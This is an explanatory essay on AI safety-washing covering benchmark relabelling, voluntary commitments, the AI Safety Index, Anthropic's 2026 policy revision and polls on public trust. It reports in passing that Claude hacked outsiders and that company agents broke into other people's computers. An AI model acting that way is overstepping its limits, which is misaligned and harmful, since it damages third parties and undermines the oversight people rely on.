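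Sometimes the scoring formula creates the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90 per cent of the time when it claims to be 90 per cent sure. One popular measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. For a model that always claims the same confidence c and is right in a share a of cases, it is:

Brier score = (c − a)² + a × (1 − a)

Lower Brier scores are better, and only the first term measures calibration. A model with 60 per cent accuracy and 60 per cent confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model with 90 per cent accuracy and 99 per cent confidence scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration alone.

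The study claims that companies relabel ability as safety to look good, especially under public or regulatory pressure, and that researchers do it to win grants. Its clearest example is Google DeepMind, which reported results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included those questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Otherwise, the study shows that many benchmarks make relabelling easy, but not that companies do it deliberately.

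A benchmark that tracks general ability may still measure something that matters. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, patients who consult them are probably safer, whatever caused the improvement. But the company deserves little credit for safety work if the improvement would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that developers claim improved safety only when they have made differential progress, meaning that safety improved by more than the gain in general ability would explain. They also warn that a low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good; marks awarded at random would also be uncorrelated with ability.

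### What later benchmark studies found

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Models with better general knowledge did better on a measure that averages performance on safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 0.71), but the correlation was only 0.16 for recognising harmless records as harmless. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which makes such swings less likely, but their correlations could also change with newer models.

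The agent study also found a simpler way to mislead. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. A developer can also choose which benchmark to report. Of the 18 models that completed the three main tests, Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at not carrying out harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless records, so a developer could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second. The exact figures are uncertain because Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analysis as exploratory.

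Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and often found only weak agreement between safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Some of these benchmarks may be bad, or they may measure different but legitimate versions of a broad idea such as bias. When researchers score the bias benchmark BBQ by the share of correct answers, it ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that this accuracy score is often the only bias result companies publish with new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had warned about much the same practice two years earlier.

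To support a charge of relabelling, a critic should compare the company's model with others of similar general ability. Suppose a new model scores 85 per cent on a truthfulness test, up from 75 for its predecessor, and the company announces a safety breakthrough. If otherwise similar models with no special safety training also score 85, the charge is fair. If they score 78, general ability explains only about 3 of the 10 points. Rivals have usually done safety work too, so if a company's model only matches theirs, its safety work may still have helped.

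### Selective language

A company can also mislead through what it chooses to discuss. The most detailed study of this is De and colleagues' analysis of 75 company documents. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took 25 relevant documents from each company by July 2025. More than a third were opinion-style articles and about half blog-style updates. Two of the researchers developed categories by coding samples, and one of them then coded the full set.

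The accountability they found unclear is the obligation to answer for past harm, rather than the duty to prevent future harm. Google, for example, urged caution about new liability rules because the wrong ones might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety".

De and colleagues also argue that the companies leave themselves room for failure by stressing how unpredictable AI is. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". That claim is convenient for a company that wants to release products early, but it is also true, and an AI company that claimed the opposite would deserve much more suspicion.

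This example shows why a close reading of language can't establish safety-washing by itself. De and colleagues had no comparison group, such as documents from drug companies or regulators, so they can't tell whether AI companies are unusually evasive. Pages that rank high in a search are probably written for a wide readership, and technical reports may assign responsibility more precisely.

A critic who accuses a company of selective language needs to name a fact that the company knew but left out, and that it could have expected to change readers' minds. Anthropic's letter to Congress, which attributed Claude's hacking of outsiders to misconfiguration, is easier to judge by this standard because investigators can compare that explanation with records of what the model did.

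### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

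OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last at 13 per cent, and the average was 53. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and none of the other five scored more than 66.7 per cent. The average could therefore not exceed 20.8 per cent. The paper gives it as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, so only the lower figure can be right.

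A company can keep its promise and still score low, because Wang, Huang and colleagues gave no point when they found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about it, since details could help thieves. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

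The commitments were hard to score because their wording was vague. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy", which could mean almost anything. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76 per cent before discussing the rest. The scores were yes or no and split about evenly, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement of 76 per cent therefore means the researchers often understood the promises differently.

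These results are good evidence that companies made public promises without showing the public how they kept them, but weak evidence that any particular company deceived the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, matched to what each company does, and a progress report after, for example, six months. An accusation based on such a report would be much easier to prove or refute.

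### The AI Safety Index

Expert panels can judge a wider range of conduct, but they bring their own views. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as test results, governance and protections for whistleblowers. They gave each company letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The table shows some of the grades. "Existential safety" concerns preparation for keeping very powerful AI under control.

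| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
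| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. They also thought that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Comparing what companies say with what they do comes closer to providing the evidence needed for a charge of safety-washing than analysing their words alone.

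Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Reviewers with different views might well have given higher marks for existential safety. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or is an average of A's and F's.

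Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to download and modify. It argued that businesses can then add controls suited to their own use, and that outsiders can inspect the model. The objection has some merit, but customers who can add safeguards can usually remove them too, so it is still reasonable to ask Mistral how it assesses danger before release. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek also didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing information.

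Readers can also take the grades to mean more than they do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. They also do not measure how often a company keeps its promises. For example, the panel that gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework also told the company to restore the promise it had just removed from that framework.

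### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's removal of its automatic stop on training is the most instructive case of an abandoned promise, because the company published both versions of its policy and gave its reasons. Under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no automatic stop. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

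Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry, rules for outside review of the new risk reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and presented the changes as improving transparency and accountability.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said it had once hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but that this had not happened.

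GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious point in favour of the revision, because a rule that discourages a company from reporting danger can make everyone less safe. But if the incentive was real, readers have some reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier judgements that its models had not reached a threshold.

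Critics replied that the change damaged trust in any promise Anthropic makes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked how far the company had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, but the promise was the company's. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pledge, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, has lost something even if the new policy is wiser. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change and replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

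Much of the dispute depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the pledge and one day had to pause. The world might have been no safer if rivals had overtaken it, but the pledge might have been very valuable if a pause by a leading company had pushed governments to act or shamed other developers into following. Nobody can settle this from the text of the policy. But the competitive pressure that Anthropic cites was easy to foresee in 2023, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it applied even when rivals carried on. By Spence's reasoning, a company that promises to stop only if its rivals do the same reveals little about itself, since a careless company could make that promise almost as easily.

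The revision broke a commitment, but it is harder to call it safety-washing because Anthropic announced and explained the change instead of presenting the new policy as the old one. The charge is more plausible for the years before February 2026, when the company got credit for a pledge it later dropped. Proving it would require evidence that Anthropic already expected to break the pledge, such as internal messages from the time. It would also be safety-washing if the company kept using the old promise to advertise itself.

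Shapero's headline said Anthropic "narrows" its pledge, Semafor's said it "eases" restrictions, and PC Gamer's said it "ditches" its defining promise. "Narrows" seems too mild, since the policy lost its central condition. "Ditches" describes the pledge fairly but leaves out the new reporting duties that came with the change. Semafor's headline also included a motive, the wish to avoid slowing down. Based on research on motive attribution, readers who saw only that headline probably judged Anthropic more harshly than readers who saw the company's argument about less careful rivals, though nobody seems to have tested this.

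### What can companies say in their defence?

A good safety policy has to change as people learn more. If models learn to recognise a test, it would be foolish for a company to keep using it for the sake of consistency. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, and readers can't tell from the number of revisions alone whether the policy got stronger or weaker. But new knowledge justifies only part of the February change, the part based on Anthropic's discovery that the policy's thresholds created a bad incentive. The change was also a response to rivals' failure to make similar promises, which affected the competition but didn't make the models any less dangerous.

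Companies can also point out that critics caught the change because they had a published promise to compare it with. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, so nobody can accuse them of weakening one. If breaking a promise brings more anger than never making one, a company would be sensible to promise nothing, much as some firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model go silent when activists punish incomplete reports.

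Critics can reduce this problem by also marking down companies that stay silent. On the institute's index, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F for safety frameworks, while Anthropic received a B- despite the criticism it has drawn. A reader who saw only news stories about companies retreating from safety commitments would get the ranking backwards. But publication makes criticism possible only if the company keeps the old versions available and says what it changed, and it doesn't excuse promises the company doesn't intend to keep.

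### How to test a charge

Someone who reads that a company is safety-washing can usually learn a lot from a few questions:

- Which statement was misleading? "Anthropic doesn't care about safety" is a judgement of character. "Anthropic said it would stop at this threshold and then removed the rule" is a claim that a reader can check against two documents.
- If the charge concerns a test score, how do equally capable models score? A critic who doesn't make this comparison can't separate safety work from general progress.
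- If the charge concerns an omission, what was the missing fact, and did the company know it at the time? A company can't conceal a fault that it hadn't discovered, although it may deserve blame for not looking.
- If the charge concerns a promise, when did the company drop it? A company that drops a rule just as one of its models is about to break it deserves more suspicion than one that does so when nothing is at stake. It also matters whether the company announced the change or left others to find it.
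- What could the company have done that the critic would have accepted? Some critics call a published warning hype and would call silence concealment. If they would have objected to either, their objection is no evidence about which companies are honest.
- Does the critic hold quieter companies to the same standard? If not, the accusation may be true and still give a false impression of which company is worse.

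## When AI companies warn of danger, does the public trust them more?

In polls taken in September 2026, most Americans shared AI companies' worries about AI and wanted its development to slow down, but only about a quarter trusted the people who lead those companies. A company might expect to seem more honest if it warns people about its own product instead of safety-washing, which makes a product seem safer than it is. The polls are weak evidence about whether warnings have that effect, because none of them measured whether a warning had changed anyone's trust. They are about AI itself, though, so they need less extrapolation than the research on tobacco and oil companies.

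### The polls of 2026

Some polls that circulated during the September debate can't show how people reacted to it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on interviews from February. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a joint study with Bentley University, was online by 7 September, five days before Amodei published his essay.

The research firm Public First began a poll for Politico on 13 September, the day after the essay, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). CBS News, Reuters, Quinnipiac University and the AP-NORC Center ran polls over the next two weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was published on 30 September, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its sample and dates. All these polls ended before companies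 signed the White House Accord on 29 September, so they don't measure the public's response to it.

The table separates belief in the danger, support for slowing down and trust in the companies.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Danger | Slowing down | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | 40% expect AI to harm society | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly | |
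| Gallup | Online by 7 September | 39% say AI does more harm than good | | 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 48% want a pause | |
| CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Most worry that AI will harm people on its own | Most would slow AI but not stop it | Most doubt that companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves |
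| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | 39% say AI is bad for society | 55% say slowing down would be good | 73% worry that companies haven't done enough to prevent harm |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | 73% are concerned about human survival | 77% want companies to stop or slow down | 24% have at least some trust in AI leaders |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | | 64% say AI is developing too quickly | |

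Many people who fear AI also distrust the companies that warn about it. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47 per cent (73 + 74 − 100) held both views. Eighty-six per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so at least 60 per cent wanted the standards and also distrusted the leaders.

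### Slow down, pause or stop?

Support for caution depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. Reuters/Ipsos asked only whether slowing down would be good or bad. Just 13 per cent called it bad, but about a third were unsure or didn't answer.

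Politico's question made a pause harder to choose because, as Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes it, choosing the pause also meant agreeing that AI is already good enough. Neither answer would quite fit someone who wants better AI but considers the risk too high. Politico asked the question in six countries, and support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in the UK.

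The 48 per cent of Americans who wanted a pause were asking for more than Amodei, who had proposed only a slower pace.

People also wanted caution long before the chief executives asked for it:

- In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 per cent said businesses should get AI right even if that slowed progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.
- In a survey for the campaigning Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.
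- In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the US ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported.

The September call therefore can't have created this majority, though it may have made the issue more prominent. Although President Trump opposed a slowdown, 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, as did 76 per cent of Democrats.

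### Did opinion change after the warnings?

The best comparison comes from a Quinnipiac question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55 per cent said it would. In late September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, 53 per cent did. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.8 points, so there was no measurable change. The share had risen much more before then, from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

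The warnings may still have had an effect. People who fear a distant catastrophe may not think of it when a pollster asks about their daily lives, and reassuring news could have offset the warnings.

The Pew and AP-NORC polls also can't reliably show whether worry about the pace of AI changed between February and September, because they asked different questions. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September 64 per cent told AP-NORC much the same. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds offered. Worry therefore appears level when everyone is counted, but among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75 per cent in February and 65 per cent in September.

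Trust is even harder to compare. Gallup's 27 per cent and Quinnipiac's 24 per cent can't be read as a trend because Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which could mean a bank or a supermarket, while Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of the companies that build it.

### Experiments on risk messages

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the US and UK different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't draw attention away from the damage AI companies' products already do, even if some executives hope it will, as many people suspect.

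*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines which warnings move people to act. It argues that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth and struggle to picture where they fit in. It also reports a test with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about extinction came last in every demographic group.

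The polls fit this ranking. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, the truck driver Ron Theusch mentions the film *Terminator* but says his main concern is job losses, including his own. Executives who warn about runaway AI are therefore describing a danger that people fear, but often less than misuse or job losses.

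These experiments measured worry and willingness to act, and a message that raises both could still lower trust in its source. An experiment on trust would need to attribute the same warning to different sources, such as Anthropic, a university and a researcher who had resigned.

### What does "more than 10 per cent" mean to a listener?

Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within the next decade. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year.

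The September polls described the danger in words, so they can't show directly how people received his figure of 10 per cent. But they suggest it would reassure some people and alarm others. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's total of 63 per cent. If the 17 per cent meant what they said, a 10 per cent risk would reassure them. It would alarm many of the remaining 37 per cent, who saw little or no risk or had no opinion.

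Putting a 10 per cent chance of human extinction into words doesn't settle how serious it sounds. The UN's climate panel calls an outcome "unlikely" if its probability is below a third, which would include extinction at 10 per cent, but few people would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Such a figure is also almost impossible to check. Suppose an observer gives equal credit to one expert who puts the risk at 10 per cent and another who puts it at 1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the observer's belief in the first expert should fall only slightly:

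0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.48

So ten years of evidence would barely help show which expert was more accurate, and if the worst happened, no one would be alive to see that the first was. The figure is still useful because it shows how worried Hubinger is.

It also gives listeners a reason to ask why Hubinger stays at Anthropic, since Coxon shared his fear and resigned. Staying is consistent with that fear if he thinks the risk would be higher without people like him there, but listeners who distrust the company have little reason to accept that explanation.

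### Is Anthropic trusted more than its rivals?

Comparisons of AI companies give mixed evidence on whether warnings build trust. If they did, Anthropic should do well, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns more often and in more detail than most. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters from 2 to 4 May. It gives each executive a net score, the share of voters with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Amodei scored −33, which was better than Sam Altman of OpenAI at −51 but worse than Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who is much less known for warnings, at −3.

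Young people ranked technology leaders differently in an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab, which asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted those leaders to act responsibly on AI. About 76 per cent distrusted Amodei, about 70 per cent distrusted Altman and 65 per cent distrusted Nadella, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*.

Age may explain the reversal, but the difference between the questions may explain it too. A net score of −33 could mean that 10 per cent like Amodei, 43 per cent dislike him and 47 per cent have no view. People who had barely heard of him would pull his score towards zero, but in a survey that asks for a yes or no, they would probably say they didn't trust him. His better score in May may therefore mean that he was less famous than Altman, rather than more trusted.

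Voters' ratings of individual companies don't favour Anthropic much either. In the May survey, voters were asked which of eight large companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and 59 per cent chose none or weren't sure. Google came first with 10 per cent. Veleonis advises organisations on public opinion, so it benefits when clients believe they have a trust problem, but the Quinnipiac figures support the same conclusion.

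### Do warnings advertise the product?

Critics have two theories about why an AI company would warn people about AI. One is that calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. The other is that fear leads governments to pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

The first theory became popular in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. The company released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while making the research harder to reproduce.

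OpenAI may have been sincere when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, even though the model looks harmless today. Nobody knew then how people would use such a model, and a sincere precaution against a harm that never comes can look just like hype. The delay also brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, which gave critics a reason to suspect the next company that delayed a release.

Anthropic tried something similar in 2026 when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This warning was easier to test, because specialists can check whether a reported flaw exists. It was also better advertising, since security teams would want to buy the same ability that makes the model dangerous. The theory that warnings serve as advertising explains extinction warnings less well, because customers don't want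 a product that might kill everyone.

Several well-known figures have made the second charge. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". He and the analyst Gil Luria raised similar suspicions about the call of September 2026. Some of these critics had interests too, since Meta was giving its models away at the time and Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

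Rules could help large companies. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for an audit, the fee would be about 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, so whether a company supports such exemptions is a fair test of its motives. An agreement between leading companies on the pace of progress deserves more suspicion because it could protect those already ahead, which is why Amodei's plan may need antitrust waivers.

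Some evidence also suggests that the fear is sincere. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Coxon quit his job at Anthropic before making his accusations, so he had little reason to advertise its products. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares, though they could also gain if regulation protected their employers. A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true, so evidence about motives can't establish how dangerous AI is.

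Much of the public probably suspects AI companies of self-interest. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that big majorities in May thought AI companies encouraged people to use AI to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities also saw scientific advances as a reason. The question wasn't about warnings, but people who already think a company wants power may conclude that its warnings serve the same purpose.

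### Would an airline talk like this?

People who reject the theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing sometimes point out that no airline would sell tickets by announcing that its planes might crash. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because frightening people about a product usually hurts sales, and few industries do it voluntarily.

But the comparison with airlines fails in two ways. First, passengers can make themselves safer by avoiding a dangerous airline, but cancelling a chatbot subscription doesn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe caused by AI, so a warning about catastrophe gives customers much less reason to leave. Second, a model that can break into well-defended computers must be highly capable, whereas a plane's danger isn't a sign of quality. The comparison is therefore weakest for warnings like the one about Mythos.

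Critics can argue that an airline's engineers would ground a flight if they thought it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, so AI companies that keep training must be either exaggerating the danger or reckless. Amodei would reply that grounding a flight keeps its passengers safe, but if Anthropic stopped training, people would still face the risk from other companies' models.

That reply applies only to dangers that other companies would create anyway. When a company's own agents break into other people's computers, pausing them removes that danger whatever its rivals do, so the company should meet the airline's standard, as OpenAI did with its September pause.

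### Is the distrust older than AI?

In August 2026 Amodei answered people who blamed the public's dislike of AI on warnings like his, in a reply reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, for reasons that go back decades, and suspect each of them of finding new ways to exploit people. He didn't think cheerful marketing would help, because most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He wrote that actually curing cancer would help, and he considered it fair to criticise AI companies for not yet delivering the benefits they promised.

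Some of the evidence supports him. In the May survey, voters viewed the executives of all eight companies negatively, and 83 per cent distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. Concern about AI also rose well before the warnings of 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023.

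But Americans distrust some technology companies more than others, which an old and general distrust of the industry can't explain. In the May survey, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. The companies in the first group sell products that people have relied on for years, which fits Amodei's advice to deliver something useful.

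Long-standing distrust also can't be the whole explanation, because opinion has changed too quickly. The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose by 11 points in the last year.

Warnings, especially about work, may have contributed to that rise. Birnbaum (2026) noted in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that the public's fears matched those of some industry figures, including Amodei, who had predicted an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent. But people could have reached that view by watching their employers adopt AI rather than by hearing warnings, and the polls can't separate the two explanations.

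About three in five Britons have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, and only people who use AI every day lean positive (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* AI companies may therefore have a better chance of regaining public trust than the cigarette maker in the CSR experiments.

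### What people do

Americans are using AI more but still trust it little. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Only 21 per cent trusted its information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. People don't need to trust a chatbot very much if they can check its answers or only want ideas for dinner.

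Young people show the same gap between trust and use. In February, 57 per cent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older adults. But among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 per cent in 2025 to 20 per cent in 2026. Altman was rated less favourably than Amodei in the May survey, yet 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT and only 6 per cent used Claude. Price, familiarity and an employer's choice of software probably matter more to most users than what a chief executive says about risk.

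In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop using its products. Around the end of February, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Many people apparently wanted to support the company, or at least to try a product they had just heard about.

The chart counts recent downloads, so a small app can reach the top with far fewer total users than ChatGPT. A free download also takes almost no effort and doesn't show that someone kept using the app. Pew finished its February survey on the 23rd, just before the surge, so its 6 per cent figure is a useful baseline for checking whether the gain lasted.

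The stand also differed from a warning because Anthropic risked losing a powerful customer, which a company pretending to have principles would have been less willing to do. Its position also had considerable public support. In March, 51 per cent of Americans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36 per cent supported it. By then, however, reports had linked Anthropic's technology to military operations in Venezuela and Iran, so some people who admired the refusal may have reconsidered.

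## Does admitting a failure protect trust?

Unlike a warning about possible harm, an admission is about something that has already gone wrong. AI companies had several failures to admit in the summer of 2026. Experiments with companies, politicians and doctors, none of them about AI, suggest that people are less harsh on wrongdoers who reveal the wrong before someone else does. The benefit is usually modest, and it can disappear when people see the admission as a tactic.

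### Speaking first

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they mention damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can. In experiments from 1993, people were less likely to find a defendant guilty if the defence did this. *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* (Claeys, 2012) describes how later researchers applied the idea to organisations. In 2003, for example, Arpan and Pompper found that organisations seemed more credible when they broke the news of their own crisis.

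Claeys reports an experiment in which 137 Belgians read about fraud at an invented computer hardware company. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and the company then either gave only the facts or added an apology. The table shows how credible participants found the company, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who revealed the fraud | Company gave only the facts | Company also apologised |
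|---|---|---|
| The company | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| The public prosecutor | 2.58 | 3.41 |

When the company gave only the facts, speaking first made it about 0.7 points more credible, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. When it apologised, speaking first made no difference. Claeys treats this pattern as statistically significant, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.056). Each group had only about 35 people, so the true advantage of speaking first with the facts alone could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

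All four scores are below the middle of the scale, so speaking first limited the damage but didn't make the company credible. Among people who read that the company had revealed the fraud itself, 23 per cent didn't recognise this when asked. People who skim a news story about an AI company probably pay less attention than people in an experiment.

Claeys suggests that a company whose lawyers won't allow an apology can protect its reputation by being the first to publish the facts. That may be good advice for the company, but it means a company can gain credibility without accepting responsibility.

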